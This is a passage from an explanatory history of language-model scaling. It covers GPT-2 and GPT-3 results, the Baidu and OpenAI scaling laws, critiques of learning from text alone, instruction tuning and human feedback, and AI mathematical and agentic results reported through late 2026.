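McCann's network still learned from labeled datasets, while Radford and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to learn from the translations and other examples already in web text. They reasoned that a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also do as well as possible on translation and every other task contained in that text. This argument doesn't establish how close a real network can get to that ideal. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would start to infer tasks from ordinary text because doing so improves its predictions.

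They also considered having a model learn by talking with a teacher, as Jason Weston had proposed in 2016. They thought this was too restrictive because the internet held a lot of text that a model could learn from without interaction.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

To test the idea, OpenAI trained four transformers on WebText, its collection of pages linked from Reddit. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, the next the size of the larger BERT, and the name GPT-2 originally meant only the largest. The table shows their results on the Penn Treebank and on LAMBADA, the missing-last-word test from 2016:

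| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 8.6 | 35.8 |

GPT-2 on its own got 52.7% of LAMBADA right, while the standard models of 2016 had got almost none. Most of its mistakes were sensible continuations that couldn't end a sentence. Filtering out very common words raised its accuracy to the 63.2% in the table, above the previous record of 59%.

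The largest model did much worse on tasks that look less like ordinary text prediction:

| Task | Text that GPT-2 continued | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Passage, earlier questions and answers, "A:" | 55 F1 | People: 89 |
| Summarizing news | Article, "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences: 21.0; first three sentences: 31.6 |
| French to English | Pairs of sentences, then a French one | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
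| English to French | Pairs of sentences, then an English one | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher |
| Factual questions | Sample questions and answers, then a question | 4.1% | Systems that search for the answer: 30% to 50% |

GPT-2 scored well only on reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries confused details such as the number of cars in a crash.

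GPT-2 gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83% when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the highest it gave any answer in the test. It also incorrectly named California as the largest US state. The questions were hard for people too, and Radford got only 14 of 100 right under the same conditions. GPT-2's probabilities were a fair guide to its accuracy, and 63% of its answers were correct among the 1% with the highest probabilities.

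These scores alone impressed few researchers, and Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 was far from usable in practice. People who already believed in larger models were interested in how the scores changed with model size. On the factual questions, the smallest model did no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question, which gets 1% right. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model. Radford and colleagues concluded that earlier networks had done poorly at such tasks largely because they were too small.

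"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, described performance as rising by a similar amount with every doubling in model size. Its LAMBADA figures are less encouraging. Accuracy rose by about six points per doubling from the smallest model to the second, four from the second to the third, and three from the third to the largest. However, all four models were still improving when training stopped.

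Memorized test text can't explain much of GPT-2's performance. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the standard language-modeling tests also appeared in WebText. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### Power laws

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already measured how error falls with scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained translation, language, image and speech models on larger and larger shares of their data, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

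$$\text{error}\approx\alpha\,m^{-\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and $\beta$ is its steepness. For models that predict words, $\beta$ was about 0.066, and it was almost the same for LSTMs with two or four layers and for a different kind of recurrent network. Better designs moved the line down but didn't make it steeper.

Theoretical work had mostly predicted a $\beta$ of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. At 0.066, the value for language modeling, it takes nearly 40,000 times as much, and at 0.30, the value for speech recognition, about ten times. Hestness and colleagues drew a hopeful lesson from these results, because larger datasets and faster computers bring predictable gains, while better designs depend on what they called "unreliable epiphany". A skeptic could still take the low $\beta$ as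 proof that language modeling was a particularly slow way to make progress.

They also warned that the line begins only once a model has enough data to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers did no better than chance until they were trained on about 25 pictures of each kind of object.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to parameters and compute. They trained transformers with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion on an enlarged WebText and fitted three formulas for the loss in nats per token:

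$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the table of token vectors. $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Each formula applies when the other two quantities aren't limiting the model's performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%.

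Little besides scale affected the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. When the models predicted books or Wikipedia articles instead of WebText, the loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel as the models grew, so larger models weren't just learning the quirks of pages that Reddit users liked.

### Extrapolating to GPT-3

The formulas let anyone estimate the loss of a model that didn't exist yet. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and the 175 billion that OpenAI chose for GPT-3, the first one gives

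$$\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{1.5\times10^{9}}\right)^{0.076}\approx2.30\qquad\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{1.75\times10^{11}}\right)^{0.076}\approx1.60$$

The difference of 0.70 nats is one bit per token, which halves perplexity from about 10 to 5.

These are the losses of models trained until they stop improving. Kaplan and colleagues found that training for this long wastes compute, and that it is better to train a larger model and stop when its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. For GPT-3, that would be 1.76 nats. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens require 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. For that much compute, the compute formula also gives 1.76 nats.

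OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of a much larger compute budget into a larger model. With ten times the compute, it recommended five times the parameters and only twice the text, and it said that "big models may be more important than big data". Baidu's results had pointed the other way. With nearly 30 times as much text, the best model was only ten times as large. DeepMind later showed with Chinchilla that OpenAI's recipe used too little text.

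The straight lines must bend eventually, because text has some entropy and the loss can't fall below it. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their own formulas contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. This point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 would use about a third of that compute, so OpenAI was planning a run close to where its formulas might fail. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of a token. At 4.3 characters per token, this is 0.57 bits per character, close to the lower bound of 0.6 that Shannon calculated in 1951. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, since the texts and alphabets differ.

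OpenAI kept using scaling laws to predict the performance of larger models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss, shortly after training began, by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The newer formula, $L(C)=aC^b+c$, includes a constant $c$ for the loss that no amount of compute removes.

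### Where LSTMs fell behind

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text and compared the loss at each position in a passage. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the beginning, but had higher loss on later tokens. This is probably because attention gives transformers direct access to earlier tokens.

The difference mattered more for prompts than the average loss suggests, because when a prompt contains an instruction and several worked examples, the model has to use text from hundreds of tokens back. An LSTM with a respectable perplexity might therefore have shown little of the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

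### How a few-shot prompt works

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "cheese = fromage" and "bread = pain", followed by "milk =". By itself, "milk =" could continue with a price or a number of calories. After the two examples, a model that knows some French will give "lait" a high probability. The examples affect the prediction only as part of the text that attention draws on. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples don't affect the next prompt.

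In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call this in-context learning. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token limit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). GPT-2's translation prompts had also contained examples, although Radford and colleagues called their tests zero-shot.

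Results on LAMBADA show how examples in the prompt affect accuracy. The test requires exactly one word to finish each passage, but the passage itself doesn't indicate this to a language model. The filter had partly solved this problem for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues instead put a blank at the end of each passage and placed completed passages before it. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, compared with an earlier record of 68.0%. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so a researcher who had tried it only on a small model would have dropped it.

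### GPT-3's scores by size

OpenAI trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The table gives their few-shot results in arithmetic, in translation and on multiple-choice questions about elementary science (OpenBookQA):

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | English to German, BLEU | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 1.4% | 3.4 | 37.0% |
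| 350 million | 4.1% | 2.9% | 12.3 | 43.6% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 2.7% | 15.4 | 48.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.9% | 17.1 | 50.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% | 20.9 | 55.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.1% | 23.0 | 55.2% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.1% | 26.6 | 60.8% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 29.2% | 29.7 | 65.4% |

Translation and science improved fairly steadily. Addition hardly improved up to 1.3 billion parameters and then rose from 12% to 56% in a single doubling of model size. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smaller models' scores or from the loss, which fell smoothly throughout. The last row exaggerates how sudden the final gains were, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the one before it, while most other steps are about a doubling.

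GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, about 25% of four-digit ones and under 10% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was doing some form of calculation rather than recalling answers.

GPT-3 did much better on the tests that GPT-2 had nearly failed. The score for translating French to English rose from 11.5 to 39.2 BLEU, and for English to French from 5 to 32.6. The larger model was only part of the cause, because OpenAI had also let more foreign text into the training data, where it made up about 7% of the words. On the factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, still below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned T5. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and beat a fine-tuned system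 that could look things up in 21 million documents.

GPT-3 also wrote short news articles from a headline. About 80 Americans judged whether a person or a machine had written each article, and they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 76% of the time about articles from the smallest version of GPT-3.

The loss came out almost exactly on the predicted line, after a hundredfold increase in compute beyond the earlier measurements.

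### What GPT-3 could not do

GPT-3's failures were just as wide-ranging. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and rewording the prompt did not help. It scored 46.8% on English exams for high school students, compared with 90% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, a test of questions asked in conversation, it scored 13 points below an early system built on ELMo.

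Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks partly because it reads only from left to right. Several of its weakest results came from tasks that involve comparing two sentences or going back over a long passage, where BERT's method of reading in both directions has an advantage. None of the eight GPT-3 models could restore a word that had been spelled backwards, at least partly because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

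Brown and colleagues also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or just recognizes one it saw during training. Its ability to translate must come from training, since a few examples can't teach a language. Performance on other tests looks more like learning from the examples. When the researchers inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, though the researchers couldn't rule out that some were in the training data.

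### The case for spending the money

Before it trained GPT-3, OpenAI had good evidence that the loss would keep falling with scale, and much weaker evidence that few-shot learning would become useful. The scaling-law paper's ten authors all worked on GPT-3 too. But GPT-2's results were still far below those of fine-tuned models. Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve as strongly with scale as the loss had, and described GPT-3 as the test of that hypothesis.

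Other companies had also scaled up their models, Nvidia to 8 billion parameters, Google to 11 billion and Microsoft to 17 billion. In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that going from 8 to 17 billion parameters had raised the score on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward.

GPT-3 was about 3.4 doublings larger than Microsoft's model, and its accuracy without examples was 8 points higher, or 2.4 points per doubling. That modest gain per doubling is consistent with the skeptics' arithmetic, but OpenAI made several doublings in one step. Including examples in the prompt added another 10 points, an effect nobody had measured at that size.

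OpenAI didn't publish what its models cost to train, so the figures here are rough estimates. Training GPT-1 took a month on eight graphics processors, which would have cost less than $10,000 at $1.50 an hour for each. In 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The cloud company Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 would take a single graphics processor 355 years and cost $4.6 million at the lowest prices of 2020.

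The cost estimate for GPT-3 covers one successful training run and excludes salaries and failed attempts. Training the seven smaller models in the table would have added only about 14%, since compute is proportional to model size when the amount of text is fixed. Stopping at 13 billion parameters would have cost OpenAI a small fraction as much, but the model of that size failed almost half of its two-digit additions. When OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, it didn't repeat the GPT-3 run because of the cost. Brown and colleagues instead estimated the bug's effect on each test and found it small in most cases.

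### What OpenAI gave up

Getting a large cluster and engineers who could keep it running was a bigger obstacle to training at this scale than finding a few million dollars. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit funded by donations. In December 2018 Elon Musk, one of its founders, emailed its leaders that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said it needed billions of dollars a year. The email was about money in general and didn't recommend language models. OpenAI published it in 2024, after he sued the organization.

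OpenAI set up a capped-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. A June email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates partly explains the investment. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI labs' competition over game-playing. He had changed his mind when the labs used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of the larger BERT model. The engineering behind the game-playing systems therefore indirectly helped pay for GPT-3. Microsoft also supplied the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

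In return, OpenAI gave up some of its independence and openness. It had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for months over fears of misuse, but eventually released them all. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers, sold access to it and gave Microsoft an exclusive license to the underlying model. It also stopped developing its *Dota 2* agent in 2019 and later closed its robotics team, although GPT-3 was not the only reason for these decisions.

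### Why Google did not do it first

Google had invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and, in 2019, trained a T5 model seven times the size of GPT-2. It was also well informed about OpenAI's approach. Radford and colleagues thanked ten Google employees for help with GPT-2's training infrastructure, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer.

Google probably preferred fine-tuning because it worked better for what the company wanted. In 2019 Google began using BERT in its search engine, where a model has to judge existing text rather than write new text. On the SuperGLUE tests in 2020, GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. A manager comparing these scores had no reason to pay for a model that was many times larger and did worse.

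David Luan, a coauthor of the GPT-2 paper who later worked at Google, gave a different reason in a 2024 podcast. He said Google's researchers each had their own allowance of computing time, which made it hard to concentrate enough computing on one project, while OpenAI was willing to make a few large bets. Luan was speaking in hindsight and had worked at the company that came out ahead, but his account fits what both companies published. The two explanations are compatible, since an organization that spreads its computing over many projects will tend to favor the ones that already score well.

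### Reactions

In a January 2020 essay, "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence", Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 was a fair test of whether a network could acquire understanding from huge amounts of text without built-in knowledge, and that it had failed. He gave it short everyday passages to continue. When he prompted it for the location of clothes left at a dry cleaner's, GPT-2 placed them at the narrator's mother's house. It also couldn't keep count of a few objects on a table.

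Marcus's examples were accurate for GPT-2 but weak evidence about larger models, because he tested only one size and the argument for scaling was about the trend across sizes. Four months later, GPT-3 had a perfect score in two-digit addition, which showed how quickly a failure of this kind could disappear. But Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis soon found new failures. In August 2020 they described giving GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead.

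The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay from the weeks after GPT-3's release, that larger networks would keep becoming more general. He reasoned that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, it can reduce its loss further only by learning harder things, such as how to follow an argument, so the last small improvements are the most valuable. He considered GPT-3 cheap compared with other large scientific projects, and thought Google and DeepMind had the means to build it but lacked the conviction.

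Branwen's reasoning explains why a small fall in average loss could come with a large change in ability, and the addition scores support this. It doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or at what size. Kaplan and colleagues had made the same point more cautiously before GPT-3, comparing the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which doesn't show which inventions caused it. Branwen was also writing after the results were known, so only his predictions about larger models could turn out wrong.

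GPT-3's abilities surprised many researchers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held in October 2020. Participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a larger model and more text, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. One compared the work of building such models to that of building particle accelerators, which also requires large teams with many kinds of expertise.

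Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, were more cautious about whether prediction was enough. They noted that the training objective treats every token as equally important, and that a useful assistant should pursue goals and not merely predict. They expected scaling up prediction alone to run into limits, and proposed adding images, reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people.

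## Objections to learning from text alone, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3's developers expected next-word prediction to run into limits eventually. Critics argued more specifically that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone, that fluent writing hides a lack of understanding, and that small mistakes would ruin any long piece of work. These arguments imply predictions about what language models would fail to do, and by late 2026 much stronger models were available to test them on. The test is imperfect because developers had by then added a good deal to next-word prediction.

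### The octopus and the parrot

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay by the computer scientist Julian Michael, traces the dispute about meaning to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the skeptical case in a 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU". They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They concluded that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text contains only form.

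Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

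The octopus argument predicts that a text-trained model will manage routine exchanges but fail on new problems that depend on how things in the world behave. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the message asking for help against a bear and got useless replies, as predicted. Gwern Branwen soon tried the same message on GPT-3 and got some relevant ones. GPT-3 had an advantage over the octopus because the web contains plenty of text about bears and weapons, but the argument was supposed to hold for any amount of text.

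In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test using the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the researchers could work out from its internal activations which squares each player held. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Training on prediction alone had therefore produced a model of what the text described. Othello is an easy case, because the moves determine the board completely, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

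The result counts against a much-quoted claim by Bender, Gebru and colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they combine, without reference to meaning, and said its text isn't grounded in any model of the world. They also argued that models were passing tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, so higher scores might bring the field no closer to general language understanding.

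Others objected only that the models lacked grounding, a connection between words and perception or action. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes a passage in which OpenAI listed this among GPT-3's limitations. On this view, models should do worst at tasks that need an intuitive sense of space and movement, and giving them images or a body should help.

### Fluent but unreliable

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, argued that readers mistook GPT-3's fluency for competence. In one of their examples, GPT-3 continued a story as if grape juice were fatal. In another, it suggested sawing a door in half to get a dining table through a narrow doorway. They concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

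GPT-3 gave the right answer about the juice when Marcus and Davis rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question. An optimist could say the model had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Both points are sound, since a model can have knowledge that it doesn't use reliably. Some who set out to expose GPT-3 changed their minds. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine, for an oral history published in 2025, that he had expected a few logic questions to show that GPT-3 was a party trick and had to admit to his group that they didn't.

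Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer GPT-3 six of the prompts that had defeated the original, and it got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran the whole set:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
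| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, but it now gave five as the answer to six frogs minus two plus three. Strict grading partly explains the small overall gain. One answer failed only because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to respond to requests, and in several of the failures it gave advice when it should have continued the story. Still, GPT-3 remained unreliable on simple questions after two years of development.

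### Errors that multiply

If a model gets each token wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no mistake is

$$P(\text{all correct})=(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer is free of mistakes only 13% of the time. LeCun and others took this as a reason to think that models writing one token at a time could never do long tasks. This estimate assumes that only one answer is acceptable and that mistakes are permanent. People also make mistakes in long calculations, but they check their work and cross out errors.

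Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, pointed out that this argument concerns how a model uses what it has learned. If the model nearly always predicts the next token correctly, a program that checks its output and backtracks could still get a good plan from it. They identified a different problem, in which training on next-token prediction never teaches the model the plan.

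The task is to find a path through a diagram in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. Suppose the center is 7, one path runs 7, 12, 31, 4 and another runs 7, 25, 9, 60. The model gets all the links in random order and has to write the path from 7 to 60. Only the first step is hard. Working backwards from 60 would be easy, because each point has just one link leading to it.

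In training, however, the model always sees the correct path up to the token it has to predict. To predict 9 after "7, 25", it only has to look up the link that starts at 25, so it quickly learns this shortcut for every step but the first. It then has to learn the whole backwards search from a single token, 25. An almost correct search still gives a wrong answer, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

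Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 examples each. All of them fit the training examples perfectly, but on new diagrams they did no better than choosing a path at random. When the networks had to write the path in reverse, even small ones trained from scratch learned the task. Another fix, which hid the earlier part of the answer during training, worked only on some of the easier diagrams.

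The experiment proves that next-token training can fail to teach a model a simple plan, but not that it usually does. The researchers conjectured that such training would also produce stories with contrived endings, but there is some evidence against this. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming couplets, often chose a rhyme word before beginning the second line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that word inside the network, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme. The reversed task also suggests that a model could avoid the problem by working backwards in notes before it answers.

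### What researchers thought in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether existing techniques, with as much computing power and data as might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and estimated agreement.

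The results cover 327 people with at least two recent publications at the field's main conferences, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and more than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter, where arguments about scaling were common. According to Sam Bowman, one of the survey's organizers, the companies that did much of the early work on scaling had little contact with academic researchers, so the sample probably missed many of the strongest supporters of scaling.

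The 17% also understates how many respondents took large models seriously, since the statement was extreme and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward general AI. Half still thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, though the leading models since then have worked without them.

51% of respondents said that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 67% said so of a model that also had images or other input. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the survey closed.

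### What developers added to prediction

ChatGPT depended on two additions to pretraining. One was instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on requests paired with good responses. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google did this using more than 60 existing datasets, which they rewrote as instructions. Their model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests of task types left out of this training, with neither model given examples in the prompt.

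Human feedback adds comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank the model's own. They trained a second network to give each response a score $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

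A 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% preference. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange text that the scoring network overrated.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* suggested that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's mistakes by hand. Their work explains some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, but InstructGPT was also better at requests that no contractor had written an answer to, and people who hadn't helped train it also preferred its responses to GPT-3's.

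Longer reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed Google's largest model a few examples with the working written out. Its score on school math problems rose from 18% to 57% without further training. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next step.

Developers then trained models to reason in this way, using problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method in which its model tried each problem several times and training reinforced the attempts that ended in the right answer. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at a difficult American math contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write much longer solutions and recheck its steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

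Developers added images and tools to language models over the same period. A model can handle an image once another network has turned it into vectors like those for tokens. To use a tool, the model writes a command, a separate program runs it, and the result becomes part of the text. An agent repeats this many times, so it can run the code it has written, read any error message and try again.

### How much comes from pretraining

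At first, pretraining used far more compute than training on human feedback. Training InstructGPT on human feedback took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A little extra training had made a small model much more useful, presumably by getting it to use what it had already learned.

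The *GPT-4 Technical Report* supports this reading. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams after pretraining, and 74.0% after further training on human feedback. The further training therefore added almost no knowledge of the kind that exams test.

The effect of training on checkable problems is harder to judge. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred tries, and training can make that rare success common. On this evidence, the extra training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. But a group at Nvidia trained a small model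 for longer, on more varied problems, and it solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt.

The gains from these additions also depend on the pretrained model. When DeepSeek applied the same method to a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of its own, accuracy on the math contest reached only 47%. The additions have grown, however. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of recent models' ability comes from pretraining and how much from the additions.

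### The predictions in late 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence against the idea that language models only recombine text. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing, wrote that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, an AI system proved a conjecture named after him. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the startup's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model.

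The theorem concerns polynomials of degree $d$ whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, and as $d$ grows this influence can shrink no faster than a power of $1/d$. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that quantum computers therefore have no enormous advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data, measured by how much of the data they must read.

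The complete proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One invalid step would have made the proof fail, so compounding errors are not an absolute barrier. A system can discard failed attempts and keep the one that passes.

Other results contradicted experts' expectations. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and many researchers were confident that $\omega$ was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. A model that only repeated patterns in what people had written would have favored 2.

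None of this shows that next-word prediction would have been enough, because developers now train models on work that can be checked, such as proofs. The models' writing also lags behind their mathematics. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper with the proof nearly impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant.

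The grounding objection has narrowed. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", which tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Models without a body can evidently learn a lot about controlling one. But the models still failed often, the robot was simulated, and the models had learned from images as well as text, as the critics had recommended.

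On long software tasks, errors still add up, but far more slowly than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the best model could finish half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of work. If $h$ is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

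$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

A model with an $h$ of one hour would finish an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time, and one with an $h$ of eight hours would finish it half the time. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. They can still be hard to rely on, because by the same formula a model with an $h$ of eight hours is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

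Marcus and Davis's warning about fluency has held up best. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, according to its November 2026 report, "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" On research tasks, the models often settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmark scores can still mislead, as the parrots paper warned. But Epoch's tasks were professional research and analysis, which are much harder than Marcus and Davis's questions about juice and doorways.

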